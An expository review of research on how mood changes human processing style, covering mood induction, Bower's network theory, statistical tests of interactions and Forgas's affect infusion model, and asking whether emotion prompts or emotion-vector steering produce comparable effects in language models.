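# Changes in Processing Style as Evidence of an Affective State in People and Language Models

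## Moods, mood induction and two kinds of effect

A mood can affect a person's thinking in two ways. It can change what comes to mind, so cheerful people recall more pleasant memories and judge strangers more kindly. It can also change how people go about a task, that is, how much evidence they use, how they weigh it, and how long and how widely they search. Psychologists call this the processing style. They began regular experiments on mood and thinking only in the late 1970s. Eich, Geraerts and colleagues (2008), in *Memory in and about Affect*, attribute the delay to the two schools that dominated twentieth-century psychology. Radical behaviourists ruled unobservable mental events out of science, and early cognitive psychologists thought of feeling mainly as something that disrupts proper thought. Researchers have since begun to ask whether anything similar happens in large language models,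 which learn from a great deal of human text to predict what comes next.

### Affect, mood and emotion

Affect is the general word for moods and emotions, whatever their cause or length. In *Affect and Thought*, the social psychologist Joseph Forgas defines a mood as mild, diffuse and lasting, with no salient cause. Someone in a low mood may be unable to say what brought it on. An emotion such as fear, anger or disgust is stronger, shorter and more conscious. Forgas works mostly with moods because their effects on thinking are fairly uniform, whereas the effects of anger or fear depend more on the situation.

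Any affective state can be described by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but an angry person is activated and a sad one usually is not. Happiness and serenity are both pleasant but differ in arousal in the same way. An experiment that compares happy people with sad people may therefore also be comparing people with high and low arousal, and either difference could explain its result.

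Incidental affect is affect whose cause is unrelated to the task at hand. For example, an examiner's cheerfulness while marking essays is incidental if it comes from a friend's letter, but not if it comes from reading a good essay. Most mood research uses incidental affect because its cause provides no evidence about the task. If the letter changes the examiner's marks, the examiner has learned nothing about the essays that would justify the change.

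### How experimenters induce a mood

People who are already sad differ from people who are already happy in many ways besides mood, so experimenters who want to isolate the effect of mood have to induce it. They usually show film clips, play music, or ask participants to recall a happy or sad event from their own lives. Some give participants good or bad feedback about their performance. An older method, the Velten technique, has participants read statements about themselves such as "I've doubted that I'm a worthwhile person". *How does this make you feel?* reports that early comparisons found both music and recalled events worked better than the Velten technique.

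*Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation*, a systematic review, includes an experiment that illustrates the procedure. Researchers randomly assigned 160 participants to one of four target moods (happy, serene, angry or sad), which together cover the combinations of valence and arousal. Some participants had up to ten minutes to write as vividly as they could about an event in which they had felt the target emotion. The rest heard four minutes of music, and then the experimenter talked them through imagined everyday scenes. Everyone filled in mood scales. Among those who wrote, happiness rose in the happy group and sadness rose in the sad group, but scores in the serene group did not change. Without the scales, the researchers might have attributed later behaviour to serenity that the writing had not produced.

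Self-report of this kind is the standard check, and film clips are effective by this measure. Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019), in *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?*, pooled 45 studies with 6,675 participants, comparing ratings after emotional clips with ratings after neutral ones. They measured the difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g), where 0.8 counts as large. Unpleasant clips shifted valence by 1.69 (the abstract gives 1.49, but the results report that as the figure for all effects combined) and pleasant clips by 1.22. Pleasant clips may have had a smaller effect partly because neutral material, such as nature documentaries, is itself soothing, which leaves less room for improvement. The studies varied a great deal, and the positive results showed signs of publication bias. Self-report also tends to yield larger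 effects than physiological or behavioural measures do, so these numbers probably overstate how well film clips work.

A participant who guesses the purpose of a study may supply the expected answer, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. *Can Sadness Be Good for You?* (Forgas, 2014) describes the usual defence, which is to present the mood induction and the task of interest to participants as two separate studies. This hides the link between mood and task and keeps the affect incidental.

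The defence does not address another weakness, which matters more when the subject is a machine. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues note that the Velten statements, and reading texts generally, may make certain ideas more available without making anyone feel anything. A participant who has just read forty gloomy sentences will think of gloomy words more easily, whatever their mood.

Acting a mood also affects memory differently from having one. In *Are Real Moods Required to Reveal Mood-Congruent and Mood-Dependent Memory?*, students pretended to be happy or sad while recounting events from their past, and two days later pretended again while recalling what they had recounted. The simulated moods biased what they remembered, but in a qualitatively different way from the real moods in an earlier study, and only the real moods made memory depend on a match between the mood at learning and the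 mood at recall.

### Semantic priming and Bower's network

Semantic priming means making a concept easier to use by presenting a related one first. *Spreading activation in emotional memory networks* (Foster, Hubbard and colleagues, 2016) summarises the standard explanation, which comes from Collins and Loftus. Concepts are nodes in a network, and links join related nodes. "Bear" has a stronger link to "deer" than to "wrench", and links grow stronger with use. When one node is activated, activation spreads along its links, so related concepts come to mind more easily.

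Experimenters usually measure priming by showing one word, then another, and timing the response to the second. People respond faster and more accurately when the two words share an emotional tone. *Valence makes a stronger contribution than arousal to affective priming* gives the example of "flower" and "wedding". But in an experiment in *The Affective Meaning of Words is Constrained by the Conceptual Meaning*, closely related meanings sped up responses even when the words' tones clashed, as with "cowardly" and "brave". The procedure does not require the participant to feel anything.

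Gordon Bower, a psychologist at Stanford, applied this model to moods in *Mood and Memory* (1981). He proposed that an emotion is a unit in the memory network, and that events that happen while a person is sad become linked to the sadness unit. When the person is sad again, for whatever reason, the unit becomes active and activation spreads to those events and related themes, making them easier to retrieve. The person then draws on them when daydreaming, free-associating and interpreting anything ambiguous. Psychologists use the term mood-congruent content for thoughts, memories or judgments whose valence matches that of the mood.

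Many experiments have found that people favour material that matches their mood. Sad readers in Bower's experiments attended more to sad material, identified with the sad character in a story and recalled more about that character. Forgas reports similar findings from other laboratories. When asked to complete the fragment "can-", happy people tend to produce pleasant words such as "candy", and sad people unpleasant ones such as "cancer". When two groups watched the same videotaped encounter, the happy judges noticed more skilled and positive behaviour than the sad ones did. *Mood-congruent memory revisited* (Faul and LaBar, 2023), a systematic review of experiments that induced moods in healthy people, found that people often have better memory for material that matches their mood, and can also falsely remember matching items that were never there. Sometimes people instead recall material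 opposite to their mood, apparently to repair it.

The theory also predicted that, if sadness is a node, being sad again should help a person recall anything learned while sad, whether pleasant or unpleasant. A 1978 experiment by Bower and two colleagues seemed to confirm this. People recalled 70 per cent of a word list when their moods at learning and recall matched, and 46 per cent when they did not. *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval* (Bower and Mayer, 1985) repeated the experiment with 48 hypnotised students, who relived happy or sad events and rated the intensity of the resulting moods at about 6 out of 10. On the simplest measures, matching moods made no difference. The students did learn pleasant words better when happy and unpleasant words better when sad. The experiment therefore supported the tendency of a mood to favour matching content but not the more general prediction,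 and Bower and Mayer conceded that the failure contradicted Bower's own theory of mood as a retrieval cue.

The congruence effect shows up most reliably in open-ended tasks, such as forming an impression of a stranger, and least reliably in quick, familiar ones. Forgas later proposed the affect infusion model to explain why.

### The cheerful examiner

An examiner might give a strong essay 70 and a weak one 50 on an ordinary day, and 76 and 56 on a cheerful day. Both marks rise, but the examiner still sees the difference between the essays as clearly as before. Bower's network easily explains this, because a cheerful mood brings pleasant associations to mind, and these make each essay seem better. So does a rival account by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, in which people ask themselves how they feel about a thing and mistake their existing mood for a reaction to it.

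Alternatively, the cheerful examiner might give the strong essay 66 and the weak one 60, shrinking the gap from 20 marks to 6. This examiner has stopped noticing much of what separates good work from bad, perhaps by skimming or by judging each essay on the neatness of its opening paragraph. Psychologists call judgment by a few easy cues heuristic processing, and judgment by the details of the evidence analytic processing. Evidence sensitivity is how much a response changes when the evidence changes. Later sections rely most on a fall in evidence sensitivity as the sign of a move from analytic to heuristic processing.

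Anyone who saw only the weak essay's mark, 56 in one case and 60 in the other, would conclude that a good mood makes examiners generous, and could not tell the two cases apart. Both changes can also happen at once. Many early experiments measured only whether judgments became more favourable, which does not show whether people weighed the evidence differently. Experiments that vary both mood and the quality of the evidence can separate the two changes.

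### Inducing emotion in a language model

Researchers have two main ways to affect a language model somewhat as a sad film affects a person. In prompt induction, they put emotional text, or an instruction to feel something, before the model's task. In activation steering, they leave the prompt unchanged and alter the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A direction in the space of those numbers can correspond to a concept. When researchers add that direction to the activations while the model runs, the model behaves as though the concept were more present.

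An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to an emotion concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted 171 of them from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, all about a character experiencing that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The vectors varied mainly along two axes, which correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81) and arousal (0.66). The researchers did not find this surprising, since simpler models of word meaning might show the same structure. In *Emotion Vectors*, Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the work on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with publicly available parameters. Nine of eleven checks passed, though steering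 behaved differently.

Emotional prompts activate the matching vectors. A message about a daughter's first steps raised the "happy" vector and one about the death of a dog raised "sad", although neither named the emotion. The vectors follow meaning as well as vocabulary: when a user reported having taken some Tylenol and asked for more, the "terrified" vector rose as the dose went from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, with every other word unchanged. However, the model had to answer these messages, so they are not a case of incidental affect, which requires emotional text before an unrelated task. Even then, the text stays in the model's context, where the model can treat it as relevant, and an experimenter cannot easily present it as part of a different study, as one can with a film shown to people.

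Steering avoids that difficulty and changes the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is the same kind of effect as the examiner giving every essay a higher mark. The results don't show whether the model weighed anything less carefully.

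It is doubtful that any of this amounts to a mood, even on the definition above, which requires a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text, and they looked for something longer-lasting but did not find it. They trained a detector to find a speaker's underlying emotion, and it did well above chance on their own test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. They acknowledge that a model could still recover an earlier emotional state from earlier context.

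Many models also offer a thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Researchers can then examine how long the reasoning is, how many options it covers and which evidence it discusses. With thinking mode off, they have to infer the processing style from the pattern of answers alone.

An emotion vector primarily represents a concept. Adding "sad" to the activations makes words like "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely, much as activating Bower's sadness unit would. If a steered or prompted model merely sounds gloomier or scores everything lower, semantic priming is enough to explain it. A change in processing style, such as no longer distinguishing a strong essay from a weak one, might show more than priming, because spreading activation predicts which ideas come up but doesn't obviously predict how finely a model distinguishes good evidence from bad. However,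 the model learned from text in which cheerful people are careless and frightened people are cautious, so activating the concept could also produce the behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues call patterns of behaviour that emotion concepts drive in this way "functional emotions", and add that these patterns do not imply that a model feels anything.

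## How to measure a change in processing separately from a change in content

Processing style is how responses depend on evidence, so to measure it an experimenter has to vary the strength of the evidence as well as the mood, as in the example of the cheerful examiner.

### Evidence, mood and their interaction

A simple model for such an experiment has four terms:

Y = b0 + b1·E + b2·M + b3·(E×M)

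Y is the response, here a rating of how convincing an argument is. E is the strength of the evidence, −½ for a weak argument and +½ for a strong one. M is the mood, 0 for neutral and 1 for the induced mood. With this coding, b0 is the average rating in a neutral mood, and b1 is the gap between strong and weak arguments in that mood. The content effect is b2, which measures how much the induced mood shifts the average rating across weak and strong arguments. The processing effect is b3, which measures how much the induced mood widens or narrows the gap between them. Statisticians call b3 an interaction because it measures how far the effect of one variable depends on another.

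Suppose that people in a neutral mood rate strong arguments 7 and weak ones 3. A good mood might change these ratings in either of two ways:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mood | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Good mood, mood-congruent content | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Good mood, heuristic processing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The average rises from 5 to 6 either way, so b2 is 1 in both cases. The coefficient b3 is 0 if the mood merely brought pleasant thoughts to mind, and −4 if people stopped using the details of the arguments. If E were coded 0 for weak arguments and 1 for strong ones, b2 would be the mood's effect on weak arguments alone. It would then be 3 in the heuristic case, which a reader could easily mistake for a large content effect.

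In persuasion research, experimenters vary E by writing strong and weak versions of a message. Gasper and Spencer (2018) review this research in *Affective Ingredients* and raise the same issue, asking when affect changes how people process a message and when it changes only how they evaluate it.

A negative b3 shows that the evidence mattered less, but not what people relied on instead. Someone who judges every argument by its author's reputation will rate strong and weak arguments alike, and so will someone who answers at random. To tell them apart, the experimenter can vary the author's reputation independently of the quality of the argument. If the mood has caused heuristic processing, reputation should still affect the ratings, probably more than before. If it has made people careless or confused, reputation should lose its influence too.

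Interactions are also hard to detect. Rohrer and Arslan point out in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that detecting that an effect weakens in one group without reversing takes surprisingly large samples. A small study that finds no interaction (b3) is therefore weak evidence that the mood did not change processing.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

A rating only indirectly measures how convincing an argument seemed, and equal increases in conviction may not produce equal increases in the rating. If a mood raised the rating of a weak argument from 3 to 7 and that of a strong argument from 7 to 9, the gap would shrink from 4 to 2. People might have used the evidence less, or the mood might have added the same conviction to both arguments while the ratings bunched up near the top of the scale.

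Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The benefit of an extra 10 km/h therefore depends on the starting speed if it is measured in time, but not if it is measured in speed.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, had made this argument for memory research. He described a hypothetical experiment in which people's recall fell more steeply in one condition than in another, and drew several possible curves relating recall to the quality of the stored information. Depending on the curve, the same data implied faster, equal or slower forgetting in that condition. Loftus concluded that if a researcher knows only that recall rises with the quality of the information, only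 crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions changes, are interpretable. Any other interaction can be removed by some change of scale.

The effect of mood does cross over in the table's heuristic example, where the good mood raises the rating of weak arguments from 3 to 6 and lowers that of strong ones from 7 to 6. If the mood had only added a fixed amount of conviction to every argument, and more conviction always meant a higher rating, both ratings would have risen, however the scale was stretched. The change from 3 and 7 to 7 and 9 could come from such a fixed addition, because both ratings rise and the scale may be compressed near the top.

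*Buy three but get only two* states that the smallest effect in a design with two levels of each variable "is always uninterpretable". In the heuristic example, strong arguments were rated 2 points higher than weak ones, averaged over the two moods. The interaction, which is half the change in that gap from one mood to the other, is also 2 points. The smallest effect is the 1-point rise in the average rating due to mood. That rise would become a fall on a scale with more room at the top, if people rated the strong arguments 12 instead of 7 in a neutral mood.

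Some interaction is also easy to find if one can choose the scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when two variables both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on an additive scale, a multiplicative scale, or both. In the mood-congruent case in the table, strong arguments beat weak ones by 4 points in either mood, but the ratio between them is 2.3 in one mood and 2 in the other.

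Rohrer and Arslan use simulated data on a company's mentoring programme to show how much conclusions can depend on the scale. Mentoring cut the probability of quitting from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among remote workers, and from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent among those on site. The drop in percentage points was larger for on-site workers, at 13.9 against 3.4, but the drop in log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1−P), was larger for remote workers, at 1.46 against 0.59. Rohrer and Arslan advise researchers to state their assumptions about scale and, where several scales are defensible, to report the results on each.

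### Choices that bunch near zero

The scale matters most when the response is a choice, because the probability of a choice cannot go below 0 or above 1. Researchers often describe choices with the logistic rule:

P = σ(τΔ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability of choosing an option, and Δ is how much better that option is than the alternative, such as the expected winnings of a gamble minus a sure payment. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter τ sets how strongly Δ affects the choice, and b is a bias for or against the option that doesn't depend on Δ. A mood has a content effect if it changes b and a processing effect if it changes τ.

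Suppose two choosers both have τ = 1, and the experimenter's offers run from Δ = −4 to Δ = 4. The first has b = 0, so the probability of accepting rises from about 0.02 for the worst offer to 0.98 for the best. The second has b = −8, so the probability rises from almost 0 to 0.02. Each extra unit of Δ raises the log-odds of accepting by 1 for both choosers. The second chooser's curve looks nearly flat because that chooser would accept half the time only at Δ = 8, and the best offer in the experiment is 4.

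The curve flattens as P nears 0 or 1 because its slope is τP(1−P). With τ = 1, the slope is 0.25 where P is 0.5, and less than 0.02 where P is 0.02. On the log-odds scale the curve becomes the straight line τΔ + b, and both choosers' log-odds rise by 8 from the worst offer to the best. Researchers therefore need to fit τ and b rather than compare raw acceptance rates.

Fitting works only if the choices contain enough information. In an experiment with nine offers, from −4 to 4 in steps of 1, each presented 100 times, a chooser with b = −8 would accept about three times in 900, mostly at the best offer. A chooser who ignored the offers and accepted one in 300 would also accept about three times, so the two would be almost impossible to tell apart. Better offers, with Δ running from 4 to 12, would distinguish them, because the first chooser's acceptance rate would rise from near 0 to near 1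 while the second's stayed flat. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, met this problem when they fitted the rule to language models' gambles, because some models prompted to act afraid almost never gambled.

A fitted τ can fall because a chooser gives the evidence less weight or because the chooser answers more erratically, so the test with an independent cue is still useful. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* raises the more basic objection that, even in a carefully fitted model of decision-making, interpreting a non-crossover interaction in a parameter depends on whether that parameter's scale deserves special status. A fall in τ from 1 to 0.5 is good evidence of a processing change to the extent that the logistic rule is a good account of how the choice is made.

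### Response time

Longer response times don't necessarily mean that people are thinking harder, because people take longest when they find two options about equally attractive. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 25 people made 70 choices between a selfish division of money and a more generous one. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the selfish option happened to be the easy choice more often in this set of offers. The difference disappeared after accounting for how strongly each person preferred one option, so it was not evidence that selfishness is intuitive and generosity takes deliberation.

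They then repeated an influential experiment in which faster responders had contributed more to a shared pot, and added two versions that changed the personal cost of contributing. The link between speed and generosity replicated in the original version, disappeared in one new version and reversed in the other. This is a problem for research on mood, because a change in content alone can change response times. If sadness makes every gamble look slightly worse, some easy choices become close calls and some close calls become easy.

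The diffusion model of two-way choices shows how many things a response time combines. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The drift rate v is the quality of the evidence a person extracts, the boundary separation a is how much they require before answering (their caution), and Ter is the time spent on everything else, such as reading the options and pressing the key. The simplified version that Wagenmakers and colleagues describe gives:

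mean response time = Ter + (a/2v) · tanh(av/2s²)

Here s is the amount of noise, by convention 0.1. With Ter = 0.3 seconds, a = 0.14 and v = 0.3, responses average about 530 milliseconds and 98.5 per cent are correct. Lowering v to 0.2 slows them to about 610 milliseconds and cuts accuracy to 94 per cent. Raising a to 0.187 instead slows them by about as much but raises accuracy above 99 per cent. Adding 84 milliseconds to Ter also slows them by about as much, without changing accuracy. A sad participant who slows down by 80 milliseconds could therefore be more careful (higher a), worse at using the evidence (lower v), or slower with the keys (higher Ter). Fitting the model to response times and accuracy together helps distinguish these explanations.

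### The number of reasoning tokens

For language models in thinking mode, the closest equivalent of response time is the number of reasoning tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model writes before its answer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe earlier work by de Varda and colleagues in which the length of a model's reasoning predicted human response times, with an average correlation of 0.57 within tasks. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, divided 160 short puzzles among 120 people and gave all the puzzles to eight models. Each puzzle asked for the better explanation of two observations. Every model reasoned at greater length on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.55 after controlling for length. That control matters when an emotional prompt makes the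 input longer.

However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between token counts and human effort on tasks with invented words. Some critics also suggest that models have merely learned to be verbose, since they reason at length about sums as simple as 2 + 2. Hu and Wang reply that the two models they tested wrote more on the harder kind of arithmetic problem in 47 of 48 comparisons. But setting those models' reasoning effort to low, medium or high barely changed the length of their reasoning on arithmetic. Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting acts as a ceiling, and that training has largely fixed how many tokens the models use on a problem.

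At best, then, token counts track how difficult a problem is. The evidence is mostly against treating a longer answer to the same problem as a deeper one. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, broke models' reasoning on logic puzzles into individual claims and traced which claims supported which. They scored how concentrated the reasoning was on what the solution required, and this score had almost no correlation with length (−0.05). Longer reasoning mainly contained more checking, and models used tokens so differently that their counts were not comparable.

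Greater length can even accompany worse answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, did better on questions about what other people believe when its reasoning stopped at 1,500 tokens than with no reasoning or unlimited reasoning. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of −0.59 between length and accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions. Question difficulty may explain part of this correlation, since hard questions produce both long answers and wrong ones.

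Chen and colleagues propose a different measure, the share of tokens for which the model's prediction settles late. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read its prediction of the next token at every layer. The prediction of a word like "and" settles early, while the result after an equals sign often settles only in the last layers. This share correlated with accuracy at 0.69 on average. But Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups and correlated the group averages, which tends to inflate correlations, and for one model on one set of problems the correlation was −0.66.

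An emotional manipulation can also fill the reasoning with text unrelated to the evidence. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. When the prompt told it to act afraid, it wrote at length about what a frightened person would pick. When the researchers instead steered it towards fear, it wrote that it was shaking and kept returning to what the question was. A token count does not distinguish this text from reasoning that compares the two sums.

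### Search, recall and category cues

Researchers can also count how much information a person looks up before deciding. A short search may be shallow, but people also stop early when the first few items are enough to decide. Gasper and Spencer note that happy people tend to rely on small samples, and that this can lead to faster and more accurate decisions. A long search doesn't guarantee that the person uses what they find, since a shopper can read twenty reviews and still buy the familiar brand. A better test is to change what the reviews say and see whether the decision changes.

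Memory for details is a common measure of how closely someone read a message. But mood also affects memory directly, so a sad reader may recall more of the gloomy details without having read more carefully. A fair test needs equal numbers of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral details. Recall rates also have the scale problem that Loftus described. Recall has a further problem as a measure for language models, because the message stays in the model's context and the model can repeat a detail that did not affect its judgment.

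Reliance on a category cue, such as a suspect's occupation or an author's reputation, is the most direct sign of heuristic processing. But the cue can also be evidence, and a careful judge should use it when the other evidence is balanced. Tak and colleagues gave models short case descriptions with credible points on both sides, added one category cue, and measured whether anger or sadness made judgments follow the cue more. Neither emotion did so reliably. Tak and colleagues suggest that thinking mode, which was on throughout, may have held the depth of processing constant. But their test balanced the facts rather than varying their strength, so it could not measure b3. A test that included some cases where the facts clearly favour one side and the cue points the other way would show whether emotion changed the weight of the cue relative to the facts.

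## The affect infusion model

A cheerful mood makes people judge a stranger more kindly but barely changes their opinion of a politician they have disliked for years. Joseph Forgas published the affect infusion model in 1995 to explain why mood affects some judgments and not others. In affect infusion, feelings, or the thoughts they bring to mind, enter a judgment and shift it towards the valence of the mood. The model is about mood-congruent content, but how much of it enters a judgment depends on the person's processing style.

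### Four strategies

Forgas (1991), in *Affective influences on interpersonal perceptions*, had already described the four strategies at the centre of the model. He thought it odd that psychologists expected a single process, taken from tightly controlled laboratory tasks, to account for all the judgments people make about one another. In *The role of affect in social thinking and interpersonal behaviour*, Forgas explains that the strategies differ in effort and openness. A person using an open strategy looks for new information and constructs an answer from it.

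| Strategy | Effort | Openness | When people use it | Effect of mood on the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Low | Closed | They already have an opinion and little is at stake | Little or none |
| Motivated | High | Closed | They want a particular outcome | None, or the reverse of the mood |
| Heuristic | Low | Open | They have no opinion yet, and little time, interest or mental capacity | Mood-congruent, if they take the mood for a reaction to the thing judged |
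| Substantive | High | Open | The case is new, complex or unusual, it matters, and they have time to think | Mood-congruent, through the memories and associations that the mood primes |

People asked about a well-known political leader usually retrieve an opinion they formed long ago. This is called direct access, and mood has little chance to affect it. Eich and colleagues describe a test by Constantine Sedikides, who asked happy, sad and neutral people to evaluate descriptions of themselves. He predicted that people would judge the central parts of their self-image quickly, from memory, but would have to think about the peripheral parts. He found that mood affected only the peripheral judgments.

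A job applicant who says what they think of the company is using motivated processing, because they mainly want to make a good impression. Forgas studied a less obvious case. Happy, neutral and sad people chose a partner for a cooperative task, either for themselves or for someone else. In the first experiment, they read twelve features of each of four candidates. Sad people preferred likeable candidates for themselves and competent ones for others. When a computer later timed each step, sad people choosing for themselves picked out social information faster than task information and spent longer reading it. Priming alone does not explain this, since a sad mood should bring the same gloomy associations to mind whoever the partner is for. The sad participants seem to have been looking for company that would cheer them up.

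Heuristic processing is common when a stranger asks an unexpected question. Forgas and a colleague interviewed almost 1,000 people as they left cinemas, asking about their satisfaction with life, their expectations for the future and political leaders. People who had seen a happy film gave more positive and lenient answers than people who had seen a sad or aggressive one. Forgas argues that the interviewees consulted their feelings because they had neither the time nor the motivation to think.

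People use substantive processing when, for example, they form an impression of a new colleague they will see every day. It resembles analytic processing, but people also use memory to fill in what the evidence leaves open. A colleague who is quiet in meetings could be shy, bored or tactful, and the observer's mood may affect which explanation comes to mind first.

According to the model, people use the easiest strategy that will produce an answer, so they turn to substantive processing only when the simpler ones fail to produce one. Their choice depends on the task (how familiar, typical and complex it is), on themselves (their goals, their mental capacity and how relevant the matter is to them) and on the situation (such as whether others are watching or accuracy matters).

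In this model, mood affects the content of a judgment under the two strategies open to affect infusion, and it also influences which strategy a person adopts. A good mood tends to encourage quick, heuristic processing, and a bad mood more effortful processing.

### Longer thinking and larger mood effects

The model's best-known prediction is that substantive thought can increase the influence of an irrelevant feeling rather than remove it. For example, an unusual person doesn't fit a ready-made category, so someone judging them has to recall similar people, interpret ambiguous traits and reconcile conflicting ones. Each step draws on memory, and mood makes some memories easier to recall than others. The more steps the judgment takes, the more mood-congruent material enters it.

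Forgas tested the model with fictional characters. Happy and sad people read about typical characters, such as a conventional medical student, and odd ones, such as a hippy medical student. Eich and colleagues report that people took longer to read about the odd characters, and that mood had a larger effect on how likeable those characters seemed.

Forgas then had participants watch happy or sad films and judge pictures of couples who were well or badly matched in physical attractiveness. Mood affected judgments of the same person more when that person appeared in a badly matched couple, so the difference did not come from the person's own features. In a further version with three degrees of mismatch, the mood effect was largest for the most mismatched couples, smaller for the partly matched and smallest for the well matched. Forgas also found that mood influenced judgments of Asian and white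 people more when they appeared in a mixed-race pair than when the same people appeared in a pair of one race.

The experiments on relationship conflicts are more surprising because the participants were judging partners they knew well. Forgas reviews them in *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*. Across three experiments, 306 people explained minor and serious conflicts in their own relationships. Sad people were more likely to blame lasting causes that affected the whole relationship, and happy people gave more lenient explanations. The difference was larger for serious conflicts. In the third experiment, done in a laboratory, people also took longer over the serious conflicts.

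Eich and colleagues argue that demand characteristics cannot explain these results. Participants would be as likely to guess the expected answer for a typical character as for an odd one, yet mood affects judgments of the odd one more.

A simpler explanation, however, is that odd characters are ambiguous as well as demanding, and a fixed bias changes uncertain judgments more than confident ones. Suppose a good mood adds 1 to the log-odds that someone will approve of a character. If the description leaves the odds even, the chance of approval rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If the description already gives a 95 per cent chance, it rises only to 98. People also take longest over uncertain judgments. Ambiguity might therefore cause both the longer times and the larger mood effects, without the extra thinking causing the extra bias. Forgas's graded result for couples fits either explanation.

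### Assimilative and accommodative processing

According to the first theories of mood and processing style, good moods reduce mental effort and bad moods increase it. Herbert Bless and Klaus Fiedler proposed in 2006 that moods instead change the kind of processing, and Forgas adopted their distinction. In assimilative processing, people use what they already know to interpret new information. In accommodative processing, they attend closely to the new information and adjust what they know to fit it. On this account, a good mood signals that a situation is safe and familiar, which favours assimilation, and a bad mood is a mild warning signal, which favours accommodation. Assimilation and accommodation can take equal effort. As evidence, Forgas notes that if happy people were making less effort overall, they would be expected to do worse on a second task given at the same time, but they do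 not necessarily do so.

Forgas tested the idea on the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain behaviour by character or opinion and to overlook outside pressure. Happy and sad participants read an essay and judged the writer's real attitude. Some were told that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that the side had been assigned, which made the essay weaker evidence of the writer's opinion. Happy participants were more likely than sad ones to treat an assigned essay as the writer's own opinion. Forgas found the same pattern in a street survey of people who had just seen happy or sad films. In a third experiment, sad participants also thought for longer, and Forgas used a statistical analysis to trace their smaller error to this difference in processing. Sad participants also remembered more details of the essay.

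The longer times count somewhat against the claim that assimilation and accommodation can take equal effort. They fit the older theory, in which sad people simply try harder, at least as well as the newer one. The result is good evidence of a change in evidence sensitivity, whichever theory is right.

An experiment on lie detection separates mood's two roles more clearly. Participants watched films that made them happy, sad or neither, and then videos of people denying a theft. Half of the denials were true, and the speakers had been promised free cinema tickets if people believed them. Forgas reports that sad viewers judged more of the speakers guilty, as one would expect if a bad mood brings suspicious thoughts to mind. He also reports that they were better at telling the liars from the honest speakers, and that only they did better than chance. A general increase in suspicion does not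 explain this greater accuracy.

Research on eyewitnesses makes a similar separation. In one experiment, students saw pictures of a car crash and a wedding. An hour later they recalled a happy, neutral or sad event from their own lives, then answered questions about the pictures, some of which contained false details. When tested later, many had absorbed the false details into their memories. Eich and colleagues report that a happy mood made this more common and a sad mood almost eliminated it. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants to disregard and control their moods. This made them more cautious about all their answers but did not reduce the difference between happy and sad participants. The instruction therefore changed their general willingness to say yes, but did not remove the effect of mood on how well they told true details from false ones. The three experiments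 in this series had 96, 144 and 80 participants, according to Nutt's (2008) dissertation, *Mood and Memory*.

Some tests of this kind keep the evidence constant. In *She just doesn't look like a philosopher*, Forgas (2011) studied the halo effect, in which an irrelevant feature of a person affects judgments of their other qualities. Happy and sad people judged a short philosophical essay, supposedly by either a middle-aged male academic or an unconventional-looking young woman. Forgas reports that the supposed author influenced happy judges more, and that a sad mood eliminated this influence. This shows that sad judges relied less on an irrelevant cue, but not that they were better at judging philosophy, because the quality of the essay did not vary.

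The model predicts that longer thinking increases bias, yet a bad mood can improve judgment by making people think more carefully. The effect of further thinking depends on what the person has to think about. In the theft videos and the assigned essays, people who paid closer attention found useful evidence. A few lines about an odd character contain little more to find, so further thinking mostly draws on the person's own associations. Forgas mentions a study by Nalini Ambady and Heather Gray in which sadness made people's judgments less accurate when they lacked informative details, because it made them deliberate more.

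### What the model rules out

The affect infusion model can be made to fit any result if researchers infer the processing strategy from the result. They can attribute a judgment that shifts toward the person's mood to heuristic or substantive processing, a judgment unaffected by mood to direct access, and a judgment that goes against the mood to the person's wish to feel better. The model can be tested only when researchers establish the strategy by some other means.

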